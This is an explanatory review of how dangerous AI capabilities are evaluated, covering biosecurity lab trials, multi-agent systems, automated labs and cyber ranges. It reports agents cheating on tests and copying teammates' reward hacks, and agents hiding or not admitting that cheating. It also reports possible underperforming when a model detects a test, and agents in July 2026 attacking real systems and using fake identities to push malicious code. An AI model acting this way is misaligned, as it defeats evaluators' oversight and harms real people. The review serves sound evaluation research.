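OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulation of physical laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's description of the evaluation, which Sequitur Research carried out. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results, which would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The work included designing the experiment, operating instruments, handling samples, recovering from mistakes and interpreting data. The model got no further guidance once a run began.

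This evaluation is much closer to an end-to-end task than a set of questions is, but the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. A good result would therefore be more relevant to a state or a large organisation than to a novice with a few instruments, and it would matter most if such an attacker had a laboratory that AI agents could run. Real experiments can also fail in ways that a simulation's designers did not anticipate and so did not include. OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory and has not yet decided what result would indicate a worrying amount of uplift.

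OpenAI has also tried to make isolated tasks more like everyday laboratory work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data from wet labs, where people work with biological samples. Many older benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which usually show experiments that worked. Laboratories also produce failed experiments, ambiguous images and contradictory observations.

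BioBasicsBench is a component benchmark because the agent doesn't have to produce the data or deal with the consequences of misreading them. But it does test data interpretation, which mattered in the Active Site trial, where novices had to interpret their own results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that models still fall short in some respects. A high score would remove one explanation for the gap between benchmarks and laboratories, but it wouldn't show that novices know which data to give the agent.

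Turner's review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) mostly examines what biosecurity evaluations measure, how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk, and what work remains to connect them. Turner, who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, covers hundreds of papers on benchmarks, human trials, DNA order screening and developers' safety policies. Even an excellent laboratory trial would provide only part of a risk estimate, which also needs a threat model.

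When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject. In the computer-based study, about 90% of novices with AI had shown no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The tasks differed and the models had changed in between, so the contrast doesn't prove that safeguards have become stricter.

### What a mid-2025 result means in late 2026

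The most durable finding of the Active Site trial may be the 6.6% completion rate of the internet group, which worked without AI. Experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do in a laboratory, and METR considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions. New AI models don't make it outdated, but it could change with different participants, more time or a task that requires the whole chain.

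Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* puts a rough limit on the average benefit that mid-2025 models gave novices in the laboratory, and says the findings give "some confidence there was not a large effect". Beating experts on a benchmark therefore didn't guarantee a large benefit in the laboratory. The result becomes outdated quickly, and it limits only the average benefit. A few unusually capable people could have benefited much more, and they may matter most to anyone worried about a rare attack.

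The same limit doesn't apply to late-2026 systems. Newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back, users have had another year of practice, and developers can add tools that the trial didn't include. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with additional scaffolding. The trial included no teams or experienced biologists, who might be better at spotting bad advice and using good advice.

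Recent benchmark scores don't show clearly how much has changed. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes Astra as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also sees little change in OpenAI's own biology tests and wonders whether the model held back because it recognised that it was being tested. These comparisons are mostly between recent models, so there could still have been a large change since mid-2025.

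The cloning results give a rough idea of what better advice alone might do. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. In the trial, a third of those who completed it also completed the other two core tasks. At that rate, about 8 of the 77 people would have finished all three, or a little over 10%, compared with the actual 5.2%. This is a generous estimate of the effect of better planning, but it leaves out any help newer models might give with the physical work and with getting started.

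An improvement of that size could matter a lot if many people had access to the model, but a repeat of the trial would probably not detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13% with a one-sided test, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. They would need fewer if they focused on a single bottleneck or on progress through the steps, but they would learn less about the whole task.

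Without waiting for such a trial, OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 Astra as having reached its High threshold for biological and chemical capability. After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Reflection has begun early laboratory trials for its more capable models.

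## When assembly adds capability that no part shows alone

Suppose three people each hold a card marked 0 or 1 and want to know whether the total is odd. One person, or two comparing cards, can only guess, but all three together always get it right. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses a version of this puzzle to show how a team can know something that no smaller group within it knows. An assembled AI system could have similar abilities, which tests of its parts would miss. Researchers have found pairs of individually safe models that can together do harmful tasks neither could do alone.

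Most of the public evidence comes from harmless tasks, where the gains from assembly are much less consistent. These gains can come from combining complementary skills, using specialist tools, making repeated attempts and checking them, or dividing up long tasks. To measure them, researchers have to compare the system with its best part alone and give both the same amount of computation, because a team of five agents reads and writes several times as much text as one agent, and a single model also does better with five attempts.

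### Choosing a model for each question

A router tries to use complementary skills by sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared routers that could choose among 20 small language models on 15 sets of questions. The models did have different strengths, with some leading in mathematics and others in code. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores:

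| How the model was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| RouterDC, the weakest router listed | 61.3 |
| The best single model for every question | 68.0 |
| Avengers, the strongest router listed | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| A model that got the question right, chosen in hindsight | 91.6 |

The strongest router scored about 4 points higher than the best single model, and the weakest scored about 7 points lower. An evaluator with each model's score on each dataset could have predicted that a good router would reach at most about 73. The best routers came close to this, probably because they had mainly learned which kinds of question suit which model. Separate scores for each skill gave a good estimate here of what the combination could do. The gain was far smaller than in the earlier example of translations and calculations because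 these models' strengths differed less.

The 91.6 in the last row overstates hidden ability because it is partly due to luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four possible answers, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, but nobody would know which. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) describes this problem as a statistical bias in earlier estimates of what a perfect router could achieve.

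Routers also have trouble with the questions where they could help most. When at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the best routers picked one of those models only about a quarter of the time. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods and found that most reached a similar accuracy, far below that of a perfect router. More training data, larger components and further training raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 percentage points. This is likely because a router has to choose before any model has attempted the question, and often can't tell from the wording which model will fail.

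Routing has not reliably helped stronger models either. Several routers, including a commercial product, failed to beat the best single model in a separate test with 13 leading models, including GPT-5.

A weak model can improve a strong one's results. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) describes a small Qwen model that learned when to consult OpenAI's o3 and how to phrase the questions. When it could consult o3 freely, the pair beat o3 alone on three of four datasets and matched it on the fourth. The researchers attribute the gain to the rephrased questions. This gain would have been hard to predict from the small model's own benchmark scores. However, the comparison may favour the pair because only the small model was trained for its role.

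### Several attempts and a way to check them

A simple way to combine attempts is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed a study by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 model-benchmark pairings. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a vote over five attempts was right 74.7%.

The study also tested debate, in which five agents answered separately, read one another's answers and then answered again. Debate scored 71.5%, about 3 points below the vote on the same agents' first answers, so the discussion took extra computation and lowered the score. Compared only with a single attempt, debate would have appeared to add 4.5 points.

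Voting helps only if right answers are more common than wrong ones. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and makes the same mistake in the rest. In a vote over five attempts, the right answer wins less than 1% of the time. But if the system can test each answer and recognise the right one, it succeeds whenever any attempt does:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 ≈ 41%

With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.5%. A checker can therefore turn a rare success into a dependable ability, even if it can't solve the problem itself. Software is often quick to check because a program either works or doesn't. A laboratory plan may take weeks to check, so the same method would help much less there.

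Many published gains from teamwork disappear when the single model also gets several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt and the researchers had also tested one model with repeated attempts. In 53 of them, the team did not beat the repeated attempts. Across all comparisons with repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than the single model on average, and they scored lower on average in all eight studies with such comparisons.

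The same paper offers a simple model of how discussion can make a team worse. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer correct it, and 10% of those with a right answer abandon it. A team that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66% after one round, because there are many mistakes to correct. A team that starts at 90% falls to 84%, because it has more right answers to lose. Both move towards 75%, the point at which corrections and new mistakes balance:

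balance point = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%

If real teams behave like this, a discussion that helps weak models could hurt strong ones, and results from last year's models may not apply to this year's. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) provides some support for this. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, in that study, gains on tasks that required tools levelled off once a single agent reached about 45% accuracy.

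### Dividing long work

Teams of agents often split a task into roles. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team of three, including a planner and an executor, against a single agent. Both used the same unchanged model and made the same number of calls. The tuned single agent scored 9.7 percentage points higher than a standard agent, and the full team scored 11.2 points higher. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only tied with the single agent, at 73.9% each.

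Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why splitting the work might not help. A summary passed from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from, and it may leave something out. An agent that made perfect use of everything it read would therefore do better working from the original material. They tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts, and single agents matched or beat multi-agent teams when both had equal reasoning budgets.

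Real agents, like the web agents described earlier, don't make perfect use of long histories. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the team can use more computation. Both conditions could apply to an attack that lasts for days, so these results from short reasoning tasks don't rule out a benefit from teams in that setting.

A team can also have an advantage when each agent has different evidence, but the agents have to share what they know and interpret it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open-weight model on a task in which each agent saw only part of the evidence. After debating, the agents did worse than random guessing among the four choices, and worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content.

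Adding agents also uses part of the token budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents and teams across 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same total reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt on average. Larger teams took more turns, which left fewer tokens per turn. The paper also presents a formula that predicts performance from the model's general ability, the task and measures of how the agents coordinated. In cross-validation, the formula explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so its predictions were rough even with the coordination measures included.

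### AutoDNA

The benefit of specialist tools is easier to see, because a language model can't move a test tube on its own. AutoDNA, which its designers described in *Nature* in November 2026, is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents control more than 20 types of instruments. A user requests an experiment in ordinary language, and agents with separate roles search the literature, choose materials, plan the work, write code for the instruments and examine the results.

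*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, preprint) compares the system's code-writing agent with and without one of these tools, a software layer that describes what each instrument can do and how to operate it. Without the layer, the agent wrote only an outline that no instrument could run. With it, the agent wrote working code, corrected a missing step and completed a routine genetic test. The measurements were statistically equivalent to those from the same test done by hand. The comparison covers only one procedure, but it shows how a tool can let a model carry out work it could otherwise only describe. A written benchmark of the procedure might have given the agent the same score with and without the layer.

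The largest demonstration stored a digital message in DNA and read it back without error. It took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) on the Chinese news site 新浪网. If every operation were independent and any failure ended the run, the system would need 99.994% reliability per operation to have a 50% chance of finishing.

Wu and colleagues count every command to an instrument as a step, and making DNA repeats the same cycle of commands many times, so the agents did not make 11,382 separate decisions. In the preprint's version of the experiment, the agents also reused a procedure saved from earlier work, and the message was a quotation of only 46 bytes. The number of steps is therefore better evidence of reliable machinery and software than of long-range planning by the AI.

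In other tests, AutoDNA made DNA with yields comparable to those of expert-optimised procedures, and found a cancer mutation that clinical testing had also found. According to EconoTimes' *AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types of Instruments* (2026), AutoDNA completed several procedures 3.2 times faster by running them at the same time. The preprint doesn't compare the team of agents with a single agent using the same instruments, so it can't show whether dividing the work among agents helped.

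News reports say that people mainly restocked supplies and cleared away waste during the long run. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the materials, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. A user may need less expertise because other people have already supplied it.

That expertise may also be hard to move elsewhere. In a commentary published with the *Nature* paper, James Zou of Stanford University writes that instruments from different manufacturers are controlled in different ways. Without a common standard, each automated laboratory could remain a custom engineering project. Zou also writes that AutoDNA first runs its code in a simulation, which in one case showed that the system was about to take a measurement before putting the sample in the instrument.

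Turner notes that the demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals, and that the paper doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work or measure how much the system would help them. Checking code for faults also doesn't establish whether anyone should run the experiment. Turner therefore wants evaluators to test what people can do with the complete system, including whether its screening catches prohibited requests. Haibo Chen, one of the laboratory's designers, says it would need a dedicated safety and security plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments.

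### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, tested assembled systems on whole tasks. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes how teams built autonomous systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, says the scoring rewarded systems for finding a flaw, proving it existed and fixing it correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy.

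The final took place in August 2025. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. The published percentages are confusing because they use different totals:

| Total used | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 63 challenges | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |
| 70 known flaws | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |

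DARPA's results page gives the first pair of percentages, and its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the second. The results page describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that the systems repaired, but they repaired 43 of the 54 identified flaws, which is 80%.

The 54 is also a total across all the systems. A flaw counts even if only one system found it, so the total resembles the hindsight score for routers and may be well above what any single system achieved.

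In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws. The improvement doesn't show how much better assembly became, because the language models and the challenges had changed too. The totals also don't include a score for a language model working alone.

The competition gives clearer evidence of what the systems consisted of. In the final, the teams spent about $359,000, with $82,000 going to language models and the rest to other computing. A test of the language models alone would have left out most of what the teams paid to run.

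DARPA's results page also suggests that finding a flaw may help a system repair it in cases where other methods of writing code struggle. If so, testing repairs separately could underestimate the complete system's ability to fix flaws, because the model would start without what it had learned during the search. In many long tasks, earlier work has the opposite effect because it leaves behind confusion or mistakes.

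The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. After the final, DARPA offered the seven finalists further prizes for work on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### AISLE and Claude Mythos Preview

A public dispute over the value of the surrounding system began in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws, tested whether much smaller models could recognise some of the same flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company isolated the relevant code, explained where its inputs came from and asked eight models to look for security problems.

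All eight models found the main flaw described in Anthropic's announcement. One of them was an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one model recovered the full reasoning behind a subtler flaw, and the models' ranking changed from task to task. Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". By "system" he means the software and expertise used to choose where to look, test the results and discard false alarms. If cheap models are good enough at recognising flaws, a company can use them to search everything.

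Critics replied that isolating the code was the hard part. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* contrasted searching a million lines of code with being given three lines that contain the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes a similar objection about how much context the small models received. The objection is serious, because telling GPT-5.5 where to look helped double its success on the website tasks in AgentCyberRange. Fort acknowledged from the start that the exercise did not test whether small models could search a whole codebase or carry out an attack.

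In a second test, AISLE gave six of the models both the flawed code and the repaired version, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms at that rate would make a broad search almost useless without further checks. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions (short sections of a program), of which 10 have a flaw. A model that flagged every flawed function and two thirds of the others would produce 10 correct warnings and 6,660 false ones. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function that closely resembles a flawed one, but someone or something would still have to sort through the warnings. This need for sorting supports Fort's point about the system but undermines the idea that the small models had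 matched Mythos Preview.

AISLE then tried to answer the main objection with a simple program, described in *System Over Model*, that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. In repeated tests, the program found Anthropic's main example with models as small as the one in the first exercise, but the flaw was already public, so the program's designers knew what a successful search should find. The new flaws it found are better evidence, and the software's maintainers have confirmed some of them. AISLE also says it found three more flaws in the same operating system after Anthropic had finished its search. This shows that Anthropic's search missed some, but any good second search might have found them too.

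The critics were right about the first exercise, but AISLE's later work suggests that fairly simple software can do some of the isolating. To separate the model's effect from the system's, someone would have to run a small model and Mythos Preview in the same software, on the same unfamiliar code, and count the real flaws, false alarms and human hours spent checking them.

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. None of the small models reproduced Mythos Preview's solution to a practical problem in exploiting the main flaw. Several proposed alternatives, but AISLE didn't test them. AISLE's exercise and a similar one both leave open the possibility that Mythos Preview is better at building usable exploits, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

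AISLE has made its search program public. If a free program and a cheap model are enough to find serious flaws, attackers could assemble such a system without much difficulty. Evaluators testing an open-weight model should include public tools like this, because attackers wouldn't have to build their own.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Joining agents together can also change what they choose to do, even if their abilities stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions prohibited, but it could also report the fault.

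In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These results concern behaviour, not capability. Seeing a cheat may have shown some agents how to do it, but the label affected their behaviour even when the code was identical. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even agents that had not seen a cheat cheated more when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

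Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped more. Three rounds after a planted agent's cheat first appeared, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in those without.

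The cheating didn't always carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so cheating rates may be quite different in ordinary work. But an evaluator who tested these models one at a time would have seen little of the cheating. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work.

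## How far end-to-end tests can be trusted, and what they cost

A cyber range resembles a real attack more closely than a set of puzzles does, but it can still misrepresent the threat. Ranges usually leave out the people who would notice an intruder, and evaluators have so few ranges that one unusual network can distort the results. Long tasks with tools and internet access also give AI systems more ways to cheat. In 2026, several systems acted against real people and computers during evaluations.

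### How much a completed run proves

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task sets a lower bound on a system's ability. It is less clear whether the system could do the same elsewhere. Evaluators can statistically predict performance on further tasks from the same set, but a real company's network doesn't come from the set that a cyber range's designers built.

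Even on a single network, a few runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. An attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and a 99% chance at the higher. In a risk model that multiplies the success rate by the number of attempts and the damage, this uncertainty alone makes the highest estimate of harm more than five times the lowest.

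With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%. AISI estimated that a run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. That is probably little compared with the cost of building a range, so a shortage of runs should be the easiest weakness to fix. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

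More runs on the same network don't show how results would differ on another. If a system's success rate varies between networks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average over two networks has a standard error of 21 points, even when evaluators know the success rate on each one exactly. With ten networks, the standard error is about 9 points. This calculation also assumes that evaluators picked the networks at random, which they usually don't.

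Testing without defenders makes systems look more dangerous than they are. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat Zero Energy, a hard range. Even that range, which had automated protection, had nobody responding to the attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching an intruder at each of 32 steps, only 19% of attacks would escape notice. A system that finishes 60% of runs on an undefended network would then finish about 12%.

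But evaluators can't just apply this discount afterwards. A system that faces no penalty for setting off alarms has no reason to avoid them, and it might act more quietly if being caught ended the run. To find out whether it would, evaluators have to put defenders in the range and end the run when those defenders would have stopped the attack.

A weak scaffold or a small token budget makes a test understate the risk. AISI found that the limit on computation also affects how fast the leading models seem to be improving. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute therefore wants readers to interpret every cyber result alongside its computing budget, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A test without defenders overstates the risk, so one that also has a small budget has errors in both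 directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

A system may also work out that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. Models can underperform when told to, so a system that recognises a test might not behave as it would in a real attack. A more convincing simulation would make the test harder to recognise, but a long task gives the system more time to find clues.

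### Prohibited shortcuts

A completed run sets a lower bound only if the system completed the task the way evaluators think it did. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had examined for cheating had attempted it in cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal in a way the task was not meant to allow. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution, attacking computers that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and its definition doesn't imply an intent to deceive.

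The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. The rates include both successful and failed attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

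If a system takes a prohibited shortcut and nobody notices, its score is inflated. Suppose a system solves a task properly in 40 of 100 runs, gets the answer by a prohibited shortcut in 12 and fails in 48. An evaluator who misses the shortcuts will report a score of 52%. Counting those 12 runs as failures gives 40%, which may be too low, because the system might have solved some of them properly without the shortcut. Leaving them out gives 45%, which may be too high if systems cheat mostly in runs they would otherwise fail. The best solution is to block the shortcut and repeat the runs, although this takes time.

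Some shortcuts are also evidence of ability. A system that breaks into the evaluator's own computers has shown a skill that an attacker could use. Finding a published answer is no evidence that a system could break into a company for which no answers are published. A real attacker doesn't have to follow the rules of a test, so evaluators should report what the system did as well as whether the run counted.

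To detect cheating, AISI uses a language model to read the record of each run and label suspicious actions. It adjusted this monitor repeatedly to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified. For published results, staff also review transcripts by hand. To the best of AISI's knowledge, none of its published scores includes a successful cheat.

Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. Models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't always reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40%. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

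These checks slow down testing, and sometimes cheating distorts the results too much to correct them. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with tools can cheat outside ranges too, by looking up the answer to a short puzzle. But longer runs leave more to review, and Vaid's experiments showed that one agent's cheating can spread to the others in a team.

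A broken task seems to make a test riskier. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### The July 2026 incident

A more serious case began four days after AISI published these findings. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the institute compared two cyber ranges by testing seven models over 122 runs. The agents had live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

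Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the test, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to persuade its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

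Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, partly because open internet access allowed one run to affect another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind. This also makes any calculation that treats the runs as separate trials less reliable.

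The agents were trying to complete the task, and AISI had not told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the task's limits to finish. But agents also went beyond those limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not explicitly ruled out using the internet in this way, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. It could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

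AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so this was not an escape from a sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases with a different cause, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, and the company later scanned about 481 million. Reviewing transcripts after a test can therefore miss serious incidents, even when the evaluator is looking for them.

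In another incident, The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models tried to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to a benchmark. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after the safeguards on leading American models hindered the work.

### Realism and containment

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing:

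- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of evaluations while they run
- a review of how it designs evaluations and the environments they run in

AISI used to give agents internet access by default in cyber ranges, but it now requires a reason for giving agents access. It has also promised more checks that each task is correctly specified and that a system can solve it by the intended route.

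Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around restrictions on data. The company considers these much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. But in October it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

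The restrictions make the tests safer but less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and contact employees. If an evaluator removes internet access, a low score may mean only that the agent lacked a tool it could easily have downloaded. Scores from before and after such a change also aren't directly comparable, which makes it harder to measure progress from one model to the next.

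Evaluators can recover some of the realism by stocking a range with common tools and copies of public documentation, and by simulating the outside world. In September, AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulations produced evidence about the same kind of behaviour as the July incident without involving a real software project. They can't show how often a real maintainer would be fooled, and evaluators can't ethically find out by deceiving strangers. Evaluators would have to use volunteers or accept a gap in the evidence.

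The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against depending only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions, using passwords and other credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. These measures have little effect on realism because they restrict the range's connection to the outside world rather than what happens inside the range.

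The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that testing has to continue. He says that criminals will use these systems whether or not anyone has tested them, so refusing to test would leave defenders ignorant of what the systems can do. He also doubts that better prompts could prevent every misunderstanding of a task.

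### People with AI and agents alone

Even a safe and realistic range usually tests an AI system by itself, but many threat models involve a person using one. AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to study that case. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, held between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a complete sequence of cyber tasks.

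| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Almost nobody in either tier completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The effects on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, so the apparent advantage for novices may be due to chance. For example, if half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39. With completion rates around 30%, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 20 percentage points, slightly more than the 18-point increase.

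The difference in speed wasn't significant either, and it is hard to interpret because the comparison includes only people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. A trial that scored only complete attacks would have missed this effect. Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

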